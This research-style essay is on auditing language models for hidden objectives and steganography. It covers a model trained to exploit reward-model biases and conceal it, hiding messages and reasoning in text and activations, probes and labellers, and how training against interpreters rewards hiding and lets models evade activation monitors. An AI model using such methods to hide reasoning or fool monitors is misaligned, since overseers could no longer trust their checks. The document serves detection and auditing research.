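One audit examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim, so the auditors knew what the aim was. The model's training data included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 mistaken preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

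Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, question the subject and look for the common cause of its odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the subject's training data found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe and then read an NLA explanation that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

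Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The researchers had trained both the autoencoder and the NLA on general text without the invented documents. The NLA still had an advantage because both of its models began as copies of the subject, whose weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford study. An autoencoder starts without that knowledge and has to learn a feature for the idea from text that rarely or never expresses it.

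The NLA's success also depended on which layer it read. At a layer just before the middle of the network, its explanations sometimes named the Oxford study. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular habits but not the reward-model biases behind them. Agents that could search the original training documents, but not the later training examples, often found the invented study almost at once, and adding an NLA did not help them.

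A verbaliser doesn't always need to start from a copy of the subject. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on twelve models that researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalisers were trained only on the original models, yet their explanations stated the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. An auditor who reads the explanations at many positions therefore has a good chance of seeing the word, but has to recognise it among the false claims.

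Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA can also reveal information that the subject model fails to report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the text itself.

In the concealed-objective audit, training had taught the subject to conceal its aim when answering, but neither it nor the secret-word models had been trained to make their activations harder to read. These successes show that an NLA can expose a concept that a model keeps out of its text. They don't show how well an NLA would work on a model that had also been trained to make its activations harder to read.

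## How hiding and detection respond to each other

If developers train a subject in ways that reward hiding, researchers will improve their interpreters in response, and the hiding may then change again. There is no long record of such a contest in neural networks, but researchers have spent more than 25 years designing ways to hide messages in digital images and breaking one another's designs.

### The contest in digital images

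A pixel in a greyscale image is a number from 0 to 255, and changing its last bit moves it by one, which is too small a change to see. The simplest way to hide an encrypted message is to replace the last bits of many pixels with the bits of the message. This can turn 100 into 101 or 101 into 100, but it never turns 100 into 99, so the values form pairs. Suppose 600 pixels have the value 100 and 400 have the value 101. If a sender replaces the last bit of all 1,000, about 500 will end up with each value, because encrypted bits are 0 and 1 equally often. A picture with no hidden message might have nearly equal counts in one or two pairs by chance, but not in all 128, so this pattern reveals the message.

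In 1999, Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann published a test for data hidden in images by bit replacement. It counts the pixels at each value and looks for pairs of values whose counts have evened out. They didn't need a collection of images without hidden data for comparison, because the trace came from the hiding method, which was well known. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) still uses bit replacement as its example of a change that the eye misses and statistical tests detect.

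Westfeld then designed F5 to avoid the trace his own test detected. F5 hides data in JPEG files. When it has to change one of the coefficients that encode the picture, it moves the coefficient one step closer to zero, which doesn't make the two values in a pair equally common. But this leaves the file with too many zeros. An analyst seemed to need the original image to measure the excess, and a careful sender would have destroyed it.

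In 2002, Jessica Fridrich, Miroslav Goljan and Dorin Hogea found a substitute for the lost original. They decompressed the suspect picture, trimmed a few pixels from its edge and compressed it again. JPEG processes a picture in blocks of eight by eight pixels, so trimming shifted the blocks and removed most of the effect of F5's changes, while the picture stayed much the same. The new file's coefficients were therefore distributed much like those of the original. An auditor of a neural network has no similarly easy way to turn a suspect model into an approximate copy of the model with nothing hidden in it.

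Senders next turned to adaptive methods, which concentrate their changes in foliage, hair and other textured areas, where a detector can't easily predict a pixel from its neighbours. Filler helped to develop one of these methods, HUGO, for the Break Our Steganographic System (BOSS) contest of 2010 and 2011. Its designers built it to make the changes that least disturbed the kind of statistics that good detectors measured.

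The contest's organisers published HUGO and about 9,000 images without hidden messages, so contestants could make labelled examples by hiding messages in copies. Contestants then sorted 1,000 new images, roughly half of which contained messages. The winning team, from Binghamton University, got about 80% right. Some of the test images came from a camera that had supplied none of the training images. This made the task harder, because a detector trained on one camera's images may mistake another camera's noise for a message. Analysts call this cover-source mismatch. Karne's Serbian sentences caused a similar problem for feature descriptions.

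A sender who protects a few hundred statistics may still disturb others. One leading detector from before the contest used 686 statistics per image, and in 2012 Fridrich and Jan Kodovský published a "rich model" with 34,671. Filler had already checked for this problem in his own hiding methods. He tuned them against one set of statistics, using 80 images, then tested them with a larger set on images from two collections. Kodovský, Fridrich and Vojtěch Holub showed in 2011 that a method tuned too closely to one set of statistics can become easy to detect with statistics just outside it.

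Neural detectors then learned from labelled images which statistics to use. In *Hiding Data in Colors* (2022), such detectors were over 93% accurate against three neural hiding methods designed to make images look the same as the originals. Against a fourth method, designed to keep the statistics similar, they scored about 50%, no better than guessing. In *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025), two settings of a hiding method made the images only slightly worse by a standard measure of quality, but much easier to detect. The researchers could not fully explain why.

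In most of these rounds, whoever moved second knew the other side's method and could design around it. The later detectors also needed many labelled examples from images like those in the test. An automated labeller is poorly equipped to detect hiding by comparison, because its designers didn't build it to counter any particular method and had no examples of hidden concepts to train it on. If the labeller's output then influences the subject's training, that training can also adapt the subject to the labeller.

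### Traces of finite precision

A sender who hides data in text from a language model could escape this contest by exactly matching the model's own distribution, which would leave a warden with nothing to detect, in the sense defined earlier. Early methods did not achieve this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* describes a conflict between making text seem natural to people and giving it the right statistics, much like the conflict in images. It also describes a method that sorts possible next tokens into groups of equal probability. Tokens seldom divide so evenly, so the method slightly distorts the distribution.

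Later methods came with proofs of security, but the proofs assumed exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. In 2026 Wenzhao Cao, Yaofei Wang and Donghui Hu published a test that exploits this rounding. Fleshman calls it the missing-tail test. The schemes it detects give each possible token a slice of the number line as wide as the token's probability. In a program that uses 32-bit numbers, the narrowest slice is about one part in four billion. Tokens less likely than that can end up with no slice, in which case they never appear.

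Each missing token is extremely rare, but a vocabulary contains many of them. For Qwen2.5, Fleshman puts their combined probability at 1.7 in a million per token of text, so ordinary output should contain one about every 590,000 tokens. A warden who saw none in 1.8 million tokens could conclude that something was wrong, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Meteor, one of the schemes that Cao and colleagues detected, had a correct proof of security, but the proof described an ideal version of the program that the sender ran.

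Fixing one problem can also create a new trace. Many secure schemes work only if the sender and receiver compute identical probabilities, down to the last bit. Fleshman tested one of these, Discop, and an older scheme that has the same requirement but no proof of security. With both, the receiver could not decode any messages when its graphics processor was a different type from the sender's, because the two types round differently. Computing with more digits fixed this for the older scheme on the hardware tested. But a warden with both the high-precision and ordinary versions of the model could then distinguish their outputs over many messages by comparing how likely each version made the text.

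Within a year, analysts had found this flaw in the secure schemes and Fleshman had designed a scheme without the missing tokens. Its unreachable probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per token, and its security proof allows for rounding. Neither trained detectors nor the missing-tail test could distinguish its text from the model's ordinary output.

The theorems about undetectable backdoors also describe idealised networks, and a real implementation might leave traces that the proofs don't cover.

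### How well models learn to hide

A subject model would have to learn to hide its meaning, whereas a developer or a criminal can install a program to hide data. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, from September 2026, measured how readily language models learn three related skills in text. In steganographic messaging, a model is given values and hides them in an ordinary-looking answer. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in an unreadable format, without trying to make the text look ordinary. In steganographic reasoning, it works through a problem inside an answer that appears to be about something else.

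The hidden problems were simple, such as keeping a running total or tracking a ball under five cups as someone rearranges them. The model had to record each intermediate result in its visible answer. The researchers measured how many of these results they could decode, and another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious each answer looked on a scale from 1 to 10.

The researchers first gave eight leading models instructions and a few examples, without training them. Several models could accurately hide messages they were given without arousing suspicion, but almost none could do the same while reasoning. The models recorded the first few results correctly and then did no better than chance. The researchers think the models worked out the first few steps internally and then just wrote down the results, as they would a message they were given.

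Reinforcement learning produced the same gap. One model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred steps, but after 760 steps its steganographic reasoning had reached only 69% accuracy on a task where chance is 50%.

The researchers then trained six models directly on correct examples. All six learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. The table shows how many steps they needed to reach 95% accuracy in the other two skills when the hidden problem was a running total.

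| Model | Steganographic messaging | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not learned in 10,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not learned in 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not learned in 2,000 |

On the cups problem, three of five models learned steganographic reasoning. Across both problems, the models that succeeded needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did for messaging.

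The one exception was a visible task that involved trying out several ways of packing items into a bag, where models learned steganographic reasoning by all three routes. Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 steps correctly, which none of the other eight models tested did. GPT-5.5 then answered the hidden problem correctly 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. In another run, the researchers explained a code to a large Qwen model but rewarded only the final answer, and the model adopted the code within about 30 training steps.

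The researchers hypothesize that the packing task is easy because it is full of arbitrary choices, whereas in other tasks the model has to read its last hidden result, compute the next one, encode it and continue a sensible answer, all in a single pass through the network. They note that ordinary transcripts of AI agents are also full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program.

To check whether the successful models used what they had written, the researchers altered one recorded value. Beyond the first three or four steps, no model recovered the correct sequence, and most carried the error forward. This is good evidence that the text was part of the computation. The other models' failures are harder to interpret, because some other code might be easier to learn and the researchers tested the most capable models only with instructions and examples.

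Messaging differs from reasoning much as holding a concept differs from using it. But the difficulty of reasoning in disguised text may not carry over to activations. A network's layers already pass values to one another without writing them down, so a subject can use a hidden concept without first learning to read its own disguised text. An activation may also leave room for arbitrary choices where later layers would otherwise ignore small differences.

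### Testing the sender and the receiver separately

Most studies of steganography in language models count a success when the receiver recovers the message. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much this can miss. It reports on 7,200 texts in which three models tried to hide short messages under six different rules. A program given each message checked whether the message could be reconstructed from the text, regardless of what the receiving model decoded.

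In 168 texts, the message was present but the receiver had failed to find it. In 706, the program found the message in a pattern of word lengths or first letters that the instructions had not specified. The same checks found no matches when the researchers paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidences.

The program could find only the patterns that its designers had thought of. With the original checks, it confirmed messages in 49.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's texts and 42.8% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's, the lowest rate of the three models. After the researchers noticed the unexpected patterns and added checks for them, the program confirmed messages in 71.0% of the same Gemini texts, the highest rate of the three, while the rate for GPT-5.4-mini hardly changed. Receivers had also recovered 946 messages that the expanded program could not find in the text, so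 other patterns may remain.

Receivers recovered many more messages after the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. On 72 of Gemini's texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 5 messages to 57, and GPT-5.4-mini from 16 to 30. An auditor who uses another model as a sentinel should therefore not take a failure as proof that the model can't read the code, since it may only need the extraction method.

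Receivers can also report messages that are no longer there. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message, Gemini still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases. For example, it returned "media molds us" for "meeia molds us", probably because its output depended partly on which phrase made sense. A labeller biased towards familiar phrases could likewise assign a feature a plausible meaning it doesn't have.

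A poor score from the labelling pipeline doesn't show what went wrong, a weakness it shares with tests that count only recovered messages. The passages may not reveal the concept, the labeller may have overlooked it, or the scorer may have failed to apply a correct description. To separate these causes, researchers could plant a known concept and check each stage against it.

### What probes detect in activations

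A hidden message can leave much clearer traces in a model's activations than in its text. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (January 2026), Westphal, Navaie and Rosas trained models to leak secrets from their prompts in ordinary-looking text, then fitted linear probes to the activations. They compared the results with those for the original models because the secret is in the prompt, so any model's activations will contain some trace of it.

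One type of probe predicted the hidden bits, so an analyst could use it only after working out the code. Through the middle layers, the leaking models looked much like the originals. At the final layer, the probes were right 95% to 100% of the time on most leaking models and about 60% of the time on the originals. An auditor who examined only the middle layers could have missed the difference.

A second type of probe was designed to recover the secret itself, without knowledge of the code. The differences were smaller, but this approach requires only a suspicion that the model is leaking something. Both types of probe worked on prompts quite unlike those in the models' training.

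As a control, the researchers trained models to produce text from which nobody could decode the secret. The probes for hidden bits detected only three of these eight models, but the probes for the secret itself still scored higher on six of the eight than on the original models. So a secret can be detectable in a model's activations even when it can't be decoded from the output.

The researchers fitted their probes to examples whose secret they knew, so probes like these can only confirm an existing suspicion. Westphal and colleagues later found that models trained against activation monitors can also learn to evade them, although new test inputs restored detection in all five models they studied.

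### When the interpreter becomes a training signal

Suppose a developer penalises a subject model whenever a feature's description mentions some unwanted concept. The penalty falls to zero if the subject stops using the concept, but also if it represents the concept in a way that the labeller misdescribes.

Let a be the reward that the subject gains by using the concept, λ the penalty when the description names it, and c the reward lost by representing it in a less convenient form that the labeller misses. The subject's net reward is

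- a − λ if it uses the concept openly,
- 0 if it doesn't use the concept,
- a − c if it uses the concept in the hidden form.

With a = 5, λ = 10 and c = 1, open use yields −5, abandoning the concept yields 0 and hiding yields 4, so training favours hiding. Raising the penalty λ to 100 makes open use worse but doesn't change the other two values. A better interpreter makes hiding harder, which raises c. If c rises to 6, hiding yields −1 and the subject does best by abandoning the concept.

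This calculation assumes that training can find the hidden form. It may not, just as reinforcement learning mostly failed to find steganographic reasoning. But a penalty based on the labeller's descriptions can guide the search. Each training step favours changes in the subject that lower the penalty, so the subject is in effect trained against a copy of the detector. HUGO's designers did similar work themselves when they studied the detector's statistics and worked out which changes would disturb them least.

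The developer also can no longer rely on that detector. Before the training, clean descriptions were some evidence that the subject did not use the concept, but afterwards the descriptions would be clean whether or not it did.

Using the labeller's descriptions to choose among finished models creates much weaker pressure to hide meaning than using them in training. Picking the best of eight models conveys at most 3 bits of information about what produces a favourable description, whereas training can provide feedback at each of thousands of steps. The pressure grows if the developer keeps making new models from the ones that passed.

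Some rewards for readable activations avoid this problem. Training with Dingeto's extra predictors compared each reading with the truth, so a subject could not earn the reward by leaving a fact out. This method works only for facts chosen in advance.

### Withheld and varied detectors

The usual response is to keep some detectors out of training. A model that has adapted to one labeller could not have adapted to a probe that its developer never used, so the probe's result is still informative. The developer has to use such a detector sparingly, because if every alarm leads to more training and another test, the process will eventually select a model that passes, and the withheld detector will have become a training signal too.

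It also helps to use detectors that differ from one another. Ghanem (2026) argues for this in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, which proposes a monitor for AI agents that secretly cooperate. The monitor would combine signs from the agents' wording, timing and tool use, so that if an agent disguised one sign, the monitor might still catch it through another. Ghanem would test the monitor only on codes absent from its training data, and against opponents that keep changing their codes in response to it.

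Using several detectors helps more when they miss different things. Suppose each of three detectors misses 30% of hidden concepts. If their misses are independent, only 2.7% of the concepts will escape all three, but if they all miss the same concepts, 30% still will. False alarms also add up. If three independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of models that hide nothing, at least one of them will flag about 14% of those models, so the auditor may have to raise each detector's threshold for flagging a model.

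Labellers that read the same passages share the same gaps, so an auditor would gain more from varying the evidence than from adding labellers. For example, the auditor could combine descriptions of passages with a probe and with measurements of how editing a feature changes the output. Adding labellers also might not help if they coordinate. Kim and colleagues note that labelling models can coordinate on deceptive labels, though in that case the labellers did the hiding rather than the model being labelled.

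### Too few confirmed examples

Image analysts can test a detector thoroughly because they can hide the messages themselves, so they know which images contain one. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping* pooled 40,000 images for each configuration and used 28,000 to train the detector, 6,000 to adjust it and 6,000 to test it.

Kim and colleagues point out that a feature comes with no correct description that researchers could compare with the labeller's. Researchers also have no natural examples of hiding to learn from. According to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

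Models built for testing fill part of this gap. They include the copies that hinted at a secret word, the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim, and the models that leaked secrets from their prompts. In each case the researchers knew what was hidden, so they could tell whether an interpreter had found it.

But there are few of these models. Testers can run one model on thousands of prompts, but if it uses the same code throughout, the prompts count as one example of a code. If a detector catches all five leaking models in a test, we can be 95% confident only that it would miss no more than 45% of similar models. Catching twelve out of twelve would lower that limit to 22%. If half of the 6,000 test images contained messages and a detector caught every message, the limit would be 0.1%.

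These limits also apply only to models like those tested. Researchers usually plant a secret with a short period of extra training, but a concept learned during a model's main training might be spread through the network quite differently. Most test models have also not been trained to make their activations harder to read. A detector that performs well on them could fail on a real case for the same reason that steganography detectors failed on pictures from an unfamiliar camera.

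Building more test models would help, especially if they hid things in different ways. Planting a secret in a copy of an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one, and researchers could hold back some of the codes for testing. They could also let models devise their own codes, since Gemini used patterns that Tailor and colleagues had not asked for or expected.

Examples known to hide nothing are harder to obtain for models than for images. An image analyst can take a photograph and be sure that it contains no message. A researcher can train a copy of a model without the planted secret, but the copy could still hide something else, so if a detector flags it, the researcher can't be certain that this is a false alarm.
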